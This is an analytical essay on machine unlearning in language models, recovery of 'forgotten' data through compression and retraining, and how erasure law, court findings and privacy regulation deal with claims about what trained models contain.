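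Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created the *TOFU* benchmark, which *UnlearningSoup* (2026) still lists among the most widely used. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from this data. They fine-tuned two small language models on all 4,000 answers, then tried to make them forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of the models only on the answers about the authors to be kept.

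To detect hidden knowledge, they looked at probabilities as well as answers. One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. The truth ratio compares the probability of false answers, such as "romance", with that of a reworded true answer:

truth ratio = average probability of the false answers / probability of the reworded true answer

The calculation adjusts for the answers' lengths. A model that refuses to name the genre but still assigns "historical fiction" a much higher probability than "romance" gets a low ratio, which indicates that it retains information about the genre.

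Forget quality, the score for forgetting, comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model's truth ratios differ from those of the comparison model that never learned about the forgotten authors. A result below 0.05 counts as a detectable difference. A separate score, model utility, measures how well the model still answers questions about the other invented authors, real authors and the wider world.

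None of the four methods in the original study passed when forgetting 1% of the authors. Some did better on larger forget sets, but only by making the model unusable. One such model described an author's career as "running running running". Later methods scored much higher. Zhang, Lin and colleagues reported the first reasonable results for forgetting half of the data, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1 on the 1% task.

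Large differences can remain despite a good score, especially on the smallest task, which is to forget 1% of the authors (two people, or 40 questions). With 40 results from each model, the test can detect a difference at the 0.05 level only if the gap between the two distributions is at least about 30 percentage points. With 400 results, a gap of about 10 points is enough. A score of 0.99 on the smallest task means that the gap was much smaller than 30 points, but only on those 40 questions.

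Real deletion requests are also harder to fulfil. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) points out that the comparison model doesn't exist in practice, since a company that had trained one could use it instead. *FAME* (2025) reports other researchers' complaint that benchmarks assume a clean separation between what a model should forget and what it should keep. TOFU's facts enter the model through a short round of fine-tuning, whereas a chatbot usually learns about real people in its main training.

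### Text that returns after compression

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether unlearning survives compression. Companies and hobbyists routinely compress models by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that they run on cheaper hardware. The researchers applied six versions of gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation to models that had learned the *Harry Potter* novels or a set of BBC news articles. They then compressed the weights to 4 bits each.

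The table gives results for the novels. The score, out of 100, measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text.

| Model | Before compression | After compression to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, keeping predictions on retained text close to the original's | 13.0 | 75.6 |
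| Gradient ascent, with further training on retained text | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Negative preference optimisation, with further training on retained text | 0.4 | 66.0 |

On average, the methods that protected a model's other abilities left 21% of the knowledge they were meant to remove, and compressing the models raised this to 83%. Compression restored nothing in the model retrained without the novels, so the text that returned in the unlearned models must have remained in their weights.

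Compressing a model to 4 bits can restore unlearned material because rounding the weights can erase the small changes made by unlearning. Developers keep those changes small to avoid damaging the model. In the researchers' example, the largest weight in a group is 200, and 4-bit storage allows only multiples of 25. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 7, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the steps are about 1.6, so most such changes survive, and the researchers found that 8-bit compression restored little.

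As a remedy, they tried making larger changes to the parts of the model most involved with the forgotten text. This prevented much of the recovery, but the results depended heavily on the settings. With one method, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

### Facts that return after retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used further training to look for knowledge that remained in a model after unlearning. Training on the forgotten facts would teach them to the model again, so they chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century. They made a model unlearn all of these facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest.

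The three unlearning methods tested were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent combined with a retain set. Most tests used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. For facts the model had learned in its main training, retraining brought accuracy on the fifth of the facts left out of retraining back to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This held for all three methods when they left the model's other abilities largely intact.

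The 88% figure overstates how much knowledge survived, because the tests were multiple choice and a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 80% on questions with four options, recovering 88% of that would mean a score of 70.4%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model would have kept 45.4 of the 55 points it originally scored above chance, or about 83%. By either measure, most of the information was still in the model.

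Recovery of invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning, was below 35% for two of the methods but stayed high for RMU. A model that had never seen these birthdays got 31.2% of them right after the same retraining, which confirms that they couldn't be inferred from one another. Deeb and Roger warn that benchmarks that add facts by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. They used only one such data set, but the warning applies directly to TOFU.

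The test can show that information remains in a model but can't prove that it is gone, because an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different way. Retraining the model on some of the facts would then not reveal the others.

### Newer methods and a challenge to the tests

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) disputes that recovery tests prove unlearning has failed. It argues that popular tests add information to the model, through the prompt or further training, so the information they recover may be what they added rather than what the model had kept. It proposes that tests add as little information as possible.

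That objection is serious for experiments that retrain a model on the text it was supposed to forget, but it applies much less to the two studies above. Deeb and Roger tested facts that the retraining didn't include, and compression adds no information about *Harry Potter* to a model. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, also found that training on unrelated data restored almost all of a model's earlier performance. In some cases, rewording the questions or adding a few examples raised its accuracy more than tenfold.

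Researchers have since made recovery harder. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) presents a method that resists relearning better than gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation on the TOFU benchmark, but still falls short of a retrained model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) targets directions in a model's internal activity that further training reverses less easily, and says the reasons for unlearning's vulnerability to relearning "remain poorly understood". A July 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, repeats an earlier finding that unlearning is about as robust as training chatbots to refuse requests, and that both mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) reports that developers test their methods with different benchmarks and measures, which makes claims of progress hard to compare.

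OpenAI's statement in Munich was therefore close to the truth for a finished model of the size it sells. But a company can always remove the lyrics from the training data for its next model.

### Removing data and preventing outputs

Even a newly trained model might not satisfy the person who asked for deletion. Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" to mean both removing the influence of particular data from a model and stopping the model from producing certain content. Achieving one of these goals doesn't guarantee the other.

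The image model CommonCanvas shows why removal may not prevent an output. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, so the data included no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. But the data included people's own photographs from places like Disney World, and the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey. Text models can similarly infer things about people who are not in their data. If a user supplies someone's age and address, a model may guess that person's health from what it learned about similar people.

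Someone also has to decide what to remove. A person who wants her pictures taken out of a training set might mean only portraits, or also family photographs and pictures with her walking past in the background. Finding them all would require software that makes mistakes. Deleting too much damages what the model has learned about other things, but the model can still produce the content if too little is deleted.

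Preventing outputs, by contrast, may leave the information in the weights, as Meta's chatbot training left the text of novels in Llama. It can also require a company to keep the data, because a filter that blocks someone's telephone number needs some way to recognise that number.

Bogen and colleagues' argument is a useful correction to claims that unlearning satisfies privacy or copyright law in general, but it doesn't show that unlearning is useless. They write that reasonable efforts may be enough in some legal settings, even if the results are imperfect. They also suspect that many people who ask for unlearning mainly care about what a model outputs.

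### When approximate methods may be good enough

Researchers who develop approximate methods often defend them on practical grounds. *SHRED* (2026) presents its method as a way to lower the cost of answering erasure requests and copyright complaints. Each of its experiments ran on a single graphics processor, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. When Guo and colleagues proposed their strict guarantee, they accepted that weaker forms of removal may meet a person's expectations equally well. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach.

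Maini and colleagues suggest that the private individuals most likely to ask for deletion appear in few documents, so a developer may be able to make a model forget them with little damage to the rest of the model. This is plausible, but the existing methods they tested failed to make models forget invented authors who appeared only in a small set of training data.

The practical defence is strongest when a company keeps the weights on its own servers. A user who can only type questions can't compress the model or train it further, so someone whose telephone number no longer appears in answers has real protection. If the company runs a compressed version, it still has to test that version. The protection also weakens if the company sells fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues used to extract suppressed novels from GPT-4o.

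The defence is much weaker for open-weight models. Anyone can retrain them, and many people compress them to run them on a home computer. Compressing a model could bring back the deleted information by accident.

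## The right to erasure applied to trained models

Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure or "right to be forgotten", lets people in the EU ask a company to delete information about them. Legislators adopted it in 2016, years before ChatGPT, and it does not mention trained models. Applying it to a model means asking whether the weights contain information about the person and whether anyone can remove it.

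### Who can ask, and for what

Anyone can use the right against a company that processes her personal data, even if she has never been its customer. She needs one of six grounds, and four of them matter most for AI training:

- The company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected it for.
- The company relied on her consent, and she has withdrawn it.
- She objects to the processing, and the company has no overriding reason to continue.
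- The company processed the data unlawfully.

Developers that train on web pages usually rely on legitimate interest, not consent, so a person seeking erasure will most likely do so by objecting to the processing. The developer must then show compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests. Article 17 also has exceptions, for example for freedom of expression and for scientific research that erasure would seriously impair. EDPB (2026), a report on European authorities' joint enforcement of the right, lists seven recurring problems. According to the law firm Matheson, one is that several authorities were uncertain about the exceptions or applied them inconsistently.

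The GDPR does not define erasure. Austria's data protection authority held in 2018 that a company could erase someone's data by anonymising it, and that complete irreversibility was not necessary. On that view, a developer would only have to prove that nobody could recover information about a person from the weights with reasonable effort, even if some trace of her remained in them.

In a hypothetical case, a sports club once put its members' addresses online, and the list spread to 40 web pages. One member, Anna, has never been in the news, but a chatbot now gives her address to anyone who asks where she lives, even with web search switched off. She objects and asks the developer to erase the address. The outcome depends on which of four answers the law accepts.

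### Nothing to erase

The Hamburg and Danish regulators held that a language model contains no personal data, so Article 17 does not apply to the weights. Technology trade bodies made a related argument to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR. They relied on Article 11, which covers organisations that can't identify the people in their data, and argued that data in a model is not personal data if the developer can't tell whom it relates to.

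*Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, the ICO's response to that consultation, warned developers not to use Article 11 to avoid their obligations. Developers have to let people supply more information that might identify them. Anna can easily do that because she has a prompt that produces her address. The EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI models similarly suggests that developers let people report memorised data along with a way to reproduce it.

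Under this answer, Anna can have her address deleted from the stored training data, which helps with future models. She can also complain about what the chatbot says, since even the Hamburg authority accepted that people have rights over a model's outputs. This requires very little of the developer, but it leaves the weights unchanged, and if the developer publishes them, anyone can get the address by using Anna's prompt.

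The premise is false in her case, assuming the prompt doesn't supply the address. It may well be true for other members of the club. If nobody can get their addresses out of the model by any reasonable means, the developer has nothing of theirs to remove from the weights.

### Blocking the address

AI developers and industry groups told the ICO that retraining a model to erase someone's data was impractical or technically infeasible. They wanted to handle erasure in the application instead, mainly with output filters. According to Leiden Law Blog, AI companies seem to have adopted this solution.

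The 2014 *Google Spain* ruling gives their case some support. The EU's Court of Justice held that Google could be required to remove links from the results for a person's name, even if the linked pages stayed online. But Google did not control those pages, whereas a developer controls its model's weights. Storing personal data also counts as processing under the GDPR, so if the weights contain Anna's address, the company is still processing it even when the filter works perfectly. The ICO thinks filters may be insufficient because they "do not actually remove the data from the model". It expects companies to be able to act on requests about the model itself if the model contains personal data.

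Filters also miss things. Privacy International's *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* calls them inherently unreliable because they can't cover every use. Suppose a filter stops 99 out of 100 ways of asking for Anna's address. If its failures are independent, a stalker who tries 200 different wordings has a chance of

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

of getting it at least once. The developer could block every answer that contains her name, but that would also remove everyone who shares it.

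The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommends a weaker filter, MemFree decoding, in its guidance on AI risks, EDPS (2025). The filter stops a model from repeating training text exactly. The guidance cites a paper by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues whose title states that preventing verbatim output "Gives a False Sense of Privacy". A model that can't write an address word for word may still give it in another language or with the street name abbreviated.

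For Anna, blocking is quick and easy, and it may stop most people who look her up. It won't protect her if the developer releases the weights, because the filter is a separate program that other people need not run. Shrishak (2025), for example, cites a Reddit tutorial on removing Stable Diffusion's safety filter. According to the same expert report, *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, users who have the weights can easily get round even safeguards trained into a model. The EDPB commissioned the report but did not adopt it as its own view.

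Nolte and colleagues argue that the right to erasure extends to the weights, but accept that some providers may be able to filter outputs instead of removing data. This is reasonable for a model that stays on the company's servers, but it is a judgement about risk, because filtering leaves personal data, such as an address, in the weights.

### Unlearning the address

The EDPS also gives the example of Jane Doe, a fictional person who wants her data deleted from a neural network. According to the guidance, nobody can identify which of the model's weights represent her data. Even if someone could, those weights might also represent other people with similar characteristics, so changing them to erase her data might not be possible. This account is consistent with research on how models link names to facts.

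The guidance nevertheless lists machine unlearning as a measure against incomplete erasure, and output filtering where unlearning "is not viable". It says that exact unlearning gives strong guarantees but requires substantial resources, and that approximate unlearning "may not entirely eliminate the data's influence". It does not say whether approximate unlearning satisfies the law.

Anyone who treats approximate unlearning as erasure has to assume that the information is gone afterwards, or at least out of reach. The recovery tests described in the previous section contradict the claim that it is gone. But approximate unlearning might still satisfy the Austrian view of erasure if the company keeps the weights private and the model no longer outputs Anna's address, even under persistent questioning. The extra training costs far less than training a new model, although the company also has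 to check that it hasn't made answers about other people worse.

If the company publishes the unlearned weights, someone might accidentally restore the address by compressing the model. Someone who wanted the address could retrain the model on other club members' addresses, which are still on some of the 40 pages, and then ask for hers, much as Deeb and Roger did with other facts.

Exact unlearning would avoid this problem, but Anna's case suits it badly. If the developer had split its training data at random into ten shards, the 40 pages would fall into an average of

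10 × (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) ≈ 9.9

of them. It would have to retrain nearly everything.

Regulators have not endorsed unlearning as a general solution. Respondents to the ICO mostly called it theoretical, and the industry gave the regulator no clear and verifiable evidence of practical ways to meet people's requests. The EDPB mentions unlearning and filters as safeguards that can count in a company's favour when an authority weighs the company's interests against the public's. But it treats such safeguards as additions to what the law already requires, so a company can't read its opinion as approving either one under Article 17.

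More specific British rules may follow. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* reports that regulations in force since May 12, 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare a code of practice on personal data in AI. The regulator was still developing the code later that month, when it published its plans for the coming year (ICO, 2026).

### Retraining or deleting the model

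Civil society groups told the ICO that developers must retrain non-compliant models on compliant data, and that unproven methods were unacceptable. Privacy International argued that companies should not distribute generative models, or offer services based on them, until people have adequate means of exercising their rights. Shrishak's report also describes deleting the model and retraining it without the person's data as the effective way to implement the right to erasure.

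The premise is that only a model that was never trained on the data is free of it. This is the best supported of the four premises, but the developer must still have its training data and find all 40 pages, including any that misspell Anna's name. If it misses a few, the new model might learn her address again. Versions that other people have already downloaded also stay in use. The GDPR requires a company to tell recipients about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but it doesn't cover someone who runs a model at home for purely personal purposes.

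Some supporters of this answer also overstate what models contain. Shrishak writes that machine learning models "are compressed versions of the training data", which would mean that everyone in the data is in the model, but models are far too small for that. If a model never memorised a person's details, retraining it would do little more for that person than deleting the stored training data.

Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 70B took about 7 million hours of chip time. At an assumed $2 an hour, repeating it would cost $14 million, which is hard to justify for one address. If the developer retrained once a year and handled 10,000 requests together, each would cost $1,400. But companies normally have to answer a request within a month, or three months if it is complex, so Anna would need a filter in the meantime.

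Shrishak describes a similar compromise. The developer would train with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much one record can affect the model. The developer would then delete people's records from the training data as requests arrived, and replace the model after enough requests. The limit has the form e^ε, as in Guo and colleagues' relaxed definition of unlearning. With ε at 0.1 for each web page, the limit for 40 pages with the same address is e⁴, a factor of about 55, which gives very little protection. The method protects people who appear once in the data much better than it protects Anna.

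### The Italian proceedings against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to test these rules against a major chatbot. On March 30, 2023 it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On April 11 it agreed to lift the ban if the company took nine measures. Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, a statement published the next day, summarises them. One was a tool through which people, including non-users, could have false output about them corrected, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible.

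That order was based on the assumption that a company can erase data even when it can't correct it. This is true of a database, where deleting a row is simple even if nobody knows the right entry, but it is doubtful for a model. Shrishak treats correction as erasure followed by adding new data, so a developer that can't erase something from the weights can't properly correct it either. The order makes sense only if blocking an answer counts as erasing the data.

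OpenAI replied on April 28, 2023. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records that the company had set up a form for objections and erasure requests and was still researching how to correct data. OpenAI said it had filtered personal information out of some training data, but this part of the record describes no method for removing a person's information from a trained model.

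In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, the first under the GDPR over generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The regulator found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before training its models, had informed people poorly and had not checked users' ages. It also found that the company had failed to report a data breach and to run a public information campaign as ordered. It did not find that OpenAI had failed to erase or correct anything in a model.

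A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On March 18, 2026, it annulled the Garante's whole decision on jurisdictional grounds (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country deals mainly with that country's authority, even for processing that affects people across the EU. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on February 15, 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before then, but the judge held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland.

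The judge in the Italian case accepted the first of OpenAI's ten arguments and did not examine the other nine, including the one about the legal basis for training. The written judgment therefore doesn't support the claim in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), published the day after the ruling, that the ruling overturned the substance of the Garante's decision. The case established nothing about what a model contains or what a developer must erase from it. The Garante had already sent Ireland its files on the breaches it considered ongoing.

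### Ordering a company to delete a model

According to the EDPB's opinion, if a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a European authority can order it to erase the data concerned, as well as fining it. Where erasing only that data is not possible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole training set, the model or both. Authorities can do this without a request from anyone affected, but the measure must be proportionate. They may consider the risks to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. They may also consider that the developer could retrain the model instead.

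The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already secured the deletion of models in settlements with companies:

- Everalbum ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the company agreed to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.
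- WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The government alleged that they had collected children's data without proper parental consent. In 2022 they agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms built with that data.
- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. A 2023 settlement barred it from using the technology for surveillance for five years. It also had to delete the images and any models developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

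None of these orders required a finding about what the model retained. The FTC only had to establish which data the company had used to build the model, which company records can show. Such an order applies equally whether or not the model memorised any faces, and no later discovery about memorisation can undermine it. The aim is to stop companies from profiting from data they should not have had, although the complaint against Rite Aid focused more on how it used its system than on how it got the pictures.

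The orders would not help Anna much. An agency acting for the public issued them, and she could not demand one herself. The models were also built for narrow purposes, so deleting them took little away from anyone else.

The core of the proportionality objection is that deleting a large language model would affect millions of users. The developer would also lose an investment of many millions of dollars and have to spend as much again on a replacement, to remove a person's address that a filter could block for almost nothing. Deletion might not protect the person any better than a filter if the address is still on the web and the chatbot can search for it.

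Nolte and colleagues reply that a law still applies when it is difficult to comply with in practice. The developer chose to train on data it could not remove, although the GDPR requires companies to build in data protection from the start. If cost were a complete defence, the companies that made their models largest and hardest to correct would have the weakest duties. Article 17 contains no general exception for expensive erasure.

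The reply is persuasive on whether Anna has a right, but that doesn't mean a regulator should order the company to delete the model. If the case concerns one address and the model stays on the company's servers, the regulator could reasonably require the company to add a filter immediately, unlearn the address with a method it has tested against recovery, and remove all 40 pages before the next training run. If the company plans to publish the weights, the regulator has good reason to insist on retraining first, because nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it.

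## What happens after research contradicts a premise

Laws based on claims about the contents of AI models are too new to show what usually happens when researchers disprove a premise. Privacy law offers an older example. For decades, legislators assumed that a company could make records anonymous by deleting names and other obvious identifiers, and they exempted anonymous records from most privacy rules. Researchers have been identifying people in such records since 1997.

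### Anonymous records that led back to people

*Broken Promises of Privacy*, by the law professor Paul Ohm (2010), collected the best-known cases. In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers records of their hospital visits. It had deleted names, addresses and social security numbers but left in each patient's ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Governor William Weld assured the public that the deletions protected patients. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the list of voters in Cambridge, where Weld lived. Six people on it shared his date of birth, three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code. She used these details to find his hospital records and sent them to his office.

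Sweeney later calculated from census data that ZIP code, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle tried to reproduce that figure from the same census but got 61%.

In August 2006, the internet company AOL published 20 million searches by 650,000 users, replacing each username with a number. Reporters from *The New York Times* traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, through her searches for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname. AOL fired the researcher who released the data, and its chief technology officer resigned.

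Two months later Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations, and said it had removed all identifying information. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find her record. Their program compared the known ratings and dates with every record, gave more weight to rarely rated films, and declared a match only if the best record scored well above the second best. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%.

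A little information theory explains why so few ratings suffice. Picking one subscriber out of 480,189 takes

log₂ 480,189 ≈ 18.9 bits

of information. A film that only one subscriber in 1,000 has rated supplies about 10 bits, so two such films come close to identifying the record even without the dates.

The percentages show how often a record was unique, not how many people the researchers named. To attach names, they needed a second source, so they compared the data with public ratings by about 50 users of the Internet Movie Database. They matched two of those users to records with near certainty, and the films those two had rated gave hints about their politics and religion.

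### The dispute over how large the risk was

Ohm concluded that data can be "either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both", and urged legislators to re-examine every privacy law. He thought the research damaged American and European law in opposite ways. American rules often list the details that count as identifying, so they protect too little when researchers identify people from details that aren't on the list. EU law covered any information that could identify someone directly or indirectly, so each successful re-identification extended it to more data, until it had almost no limits.

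Others thought the alarm was overdone. Yakowitz (2011), in *Tragedy of the Data Commons*, argued that legal scholars had misread the computer science and that anonymised data rarely, if ever, harmed anyone. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, went back to the Weld case. The voter list had 54,805 names, about 55% of the city's population, so an unregistered man with Weld's birthday could have been the patient. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in Weld's ZIP code, and Barth-Jones put the chance that none of them shared his birthday at

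(364/365)¹⁷⁴ ≈ 62%.

This overstates the doubt, because the voter list had already ruled out the registered men. He estimates that 35% of adults in Cambridge were unregistered. If the same share of the 174 men were unregistered, only about 61 remain and the chance rises to about 85%. He is right that the list alone did not prove the match. He is also right that Weld was an easy target, since television stations had shown Weld collapsing at a graduation ceremony and newspapers had reported his hospital stay.

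His better evidence comes from records that hospitals had stripped of identifying details under stricter rules adopted after Sweeney's work. In 2011 a team working for the US government used a commercial database to try to identify patients in about 15,000 such records. The hospital system confirmed two correct matches, or 0.013% of the records. That result applies only to basic hospital records and one kind of attack. *No silver bullet*, a reply to a 2014 defence of anonymisation, cites a study of location data in which two randomly chosen points, likely to be a person's home and workplace, singled out more than half of the users.

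### What the law changed and what it kept

Sweeney's work quickly reached US regulators at the Department of Health and Human Services, which was then writing privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 law on health insurance. The department's 1999 proposal said that 97% of the people in Cambridge in a database with only birth dates and nine-digit ZIP codes "could be identified with certainty". The result was based on a list of about half the residents and didn't support a claim that strong, so the department replaced one exaggerated premise with another. Its remedy was still sensible. Under the rule that took effect in 2003, hospitals can share records freely if they remove 18 kinds of identifier, including by cutting dates of birth to the year and ZIP codes to three digits, or if an expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small.

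The AOL and Netflix cases changed much less. Congress ordered guidance on de-identification in 2009, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in November 2012, according to McGuireWoods' *HIPAA De-Identification Guidance Published* (2012). HHS kept both methods and all 18 identifiers, and the same list still applied in 2026. The exemption for stripped records had rested on the claim that they were anonymous. HHS gave up that claim, acknowledging that the remaining risk "is not zero", but kept the exemption.

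EU legislators also kept the exemption for anonymous information when they replaced the 1995 directive that Ohm criticised with the GDPR. The GDPR does treat records with codes in place of names as personal data if someone could trace them to a person using additional information, as was true of the records AOL published. The Court of Justice later qualified this rule in *EDPS v SRB*. Under the GDPR, anyone assessing anonymity must also consider the cost, the time and the technology available, so whether data counts as anonymous can change without an amendment.

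Companies were also slow to learn. In 2009, three years after the first results on re-identifying people from its ratings, Netflix announced a second contest, this time with subscribers' ages, sex and ZIP codes. It dropped the plan in 2010 after a lawsuit and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (2025) reported that many executives, policymakers and legislators still believed simple, risk-free anonymisation was possible. In the debate over language models, Pesch notes a similar mismatch between the law, which treats data as either anonymous or personal, and identifiability, which is technically a matter of degree.

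### Why courts seldom revise their facts

Appeal courts correct errors of law far more readily than errors of fact. In the American federal system, they accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless these are "clearly erroneous". English appeal courts are similarly deferential. In December 2025, in the High Court case *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith refused Stability permission to challenge her findings about trade marks because they were "neither wrong nor rationally insupportable". The same deference would have applied to her finding that Stable Diffusion stores no images, even if Getty had contested it at trial. She also noted that Stability had retired all versions of the models concerned, so her findings are about software the company no longer offers.

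In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria ruled without a trial, so an appeal court would look at his reasoning afresh, but normally only on the evidence already in the file. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the appeal court has to accept the first court's findings unless it has concrete reasons to doubt them. OpenAI can point to the short matches for some songs, which don't show that its models contained the whole lyrics.

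Once a judgment is final, new research can rarely reopen it:

- In the United States, Rule 60(b) of the federal rules of civil procedure allows it for new evidence that the losing party could not have found in time with reasonable diligence. The party must apply within a year.
- In England, *Ladd v Marshall*, a 1954 case, set the test for new evidence on appeal. The party could not have obtained it for the trial with reasonable diligence, it would probably have had an important influence on the result, and it must be credible. Reopening a case after the appeal is harder still.
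- In Germany, the code of civil procedure lists the permitted grounds, such as perjury, forgery or a newly found document. A new scientific report is not among them.

German law makes an exception for paternity cases, where a new expert opinion on parentage can reopen a final decision. Legislators have made no such exception for findings about AI models.

The diligence requirement is especially hard to meet in cases about open-weight models, because either side could have tested the model before trial. In *Getty*, the experts cited the study that had extracted images from Stable Diffusion. A claimant suing over a commercial model with secret weights has a better excuse for not having tested it. A claimant also could not have used an extraction method invented after the trial, but American courts generally want evidence that existed at the time of the trial, and they are wary of new expert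 opinions about old facts.

Judge Chhabria could still revise his ruling while the plaintiffs' remaining claim against Meta is pending, because American judges may change interim decisions until they enter a final judgment. The plaintiffs would have to explain why they hadn't relied on the study by Cooper and colleagues, which appeared a month before he ruled. The study wouldn't help Richard Kadrey, because it found that Meta's model had memorized very little of his novel *Sandman Slim*.

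### Guidance and statutes

A regulator can change its guidance at any time, without waiting for a case or hearing evidence. That makes a premise in guidance the easiest kind to correct, but the correction may be hard to see. If the head of the Hamburg authority did abandon its view at the Cologne hearing, as Pesch reports, only the people in the courtroom learned of it directly. A company reading the authority's 2024 paper would find no sign of the change.

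Guidance is also less binding than its readers may assume. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* carries a notice that it lacks the force of law. Rewriting that guidance would not change the 18 identifiers, because they are in the rule itself.

Statutes usually stay as they are until a scheduled review or political pressure prompts a change. The EU adopted its text and data mining exception in a 2019 directive, with the first review due no earlier than June 2026. The European Commission has to report on the GDPR every four years. In the UK, the government had to report on the use of copyright works in AI development by March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image Loses Copyright Infringement Claim Against Stability AI*. The UK copyright act that Getty relied on in that case dates from 1988. None of these reviews changes the law unless legislators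 act on it.

American courts can sometimes act first. The 1924 rent control case mentioned in the first section, *Chastleton v. Sinclair*, arose from a housing shortage in Washington during and after the First World War. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a law that depends on an emergency or another "certain state of facts" may cease to operate if the facts change. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the emergency had ended.

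In *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court upheld a 1923 ban on the interstate shipment of "filled milk", skimmed milk with vegetable fat in place of cream. It added that a company could challenge such a law by showing that the facts behind it no longer existed. Carolene Products, by then called Milnot, did so in 1972, when a federal court in Illinois found that very similar products were legally on sale and held that the ban could no longer apply to Milnot's.

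The doctrine applies only to laws whose constitutional validity depends on the facts, and the challenger must show that no reasonable basis for the law remains, so a scientific dispute is not enough. A company attacking California's privacy act, for example, would have to show that legislators could not reasonably believe AI systems can output personal information, and extraction research shows that they can. The doctrine also does not let an author reopen a finding about a model in someone else's lawsuit.

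### The cases on models compared

The table sets out how the main premises about models have fared. Periods without a correction run to early December 2026.

| Premise | Who asserted it | Route into law | Contrary evidence | Kind of failure | Correction so far | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models hold no copies of training data | OpenAI and Google, 2023 | Submissions to the US Copyright Office | Text extracted from GPT-2 in 2021; later, nearly whole books from other models | False as a general denial | The Office said in May 2025 that memorised works may count as copies | Under 2 years |
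| Llama outputs at most about 50 words of the plaintiffs' books | Meta's expert | Finding in *Kadrey* | Slightly more of *Sandman Slim*; nearly all of *Harry Potter* | Nearly right for the books tested, false for some others | None | None after 17 months |
| Stable Diffusion stores no training images | Stability; Getty did not dispute it | Concession and finding in *Getty* | 109 images extracted from an early version | True of most images, false of some | None; the appeal concerns the law | None after 13 months |
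| A model that only reflects learned patterns contains no copy | OpenAI | Argument in *GEMA* | Matching lyrics produced without web search | True description, wrong conclusion | The court rejected it | Rejected in the first judgment |
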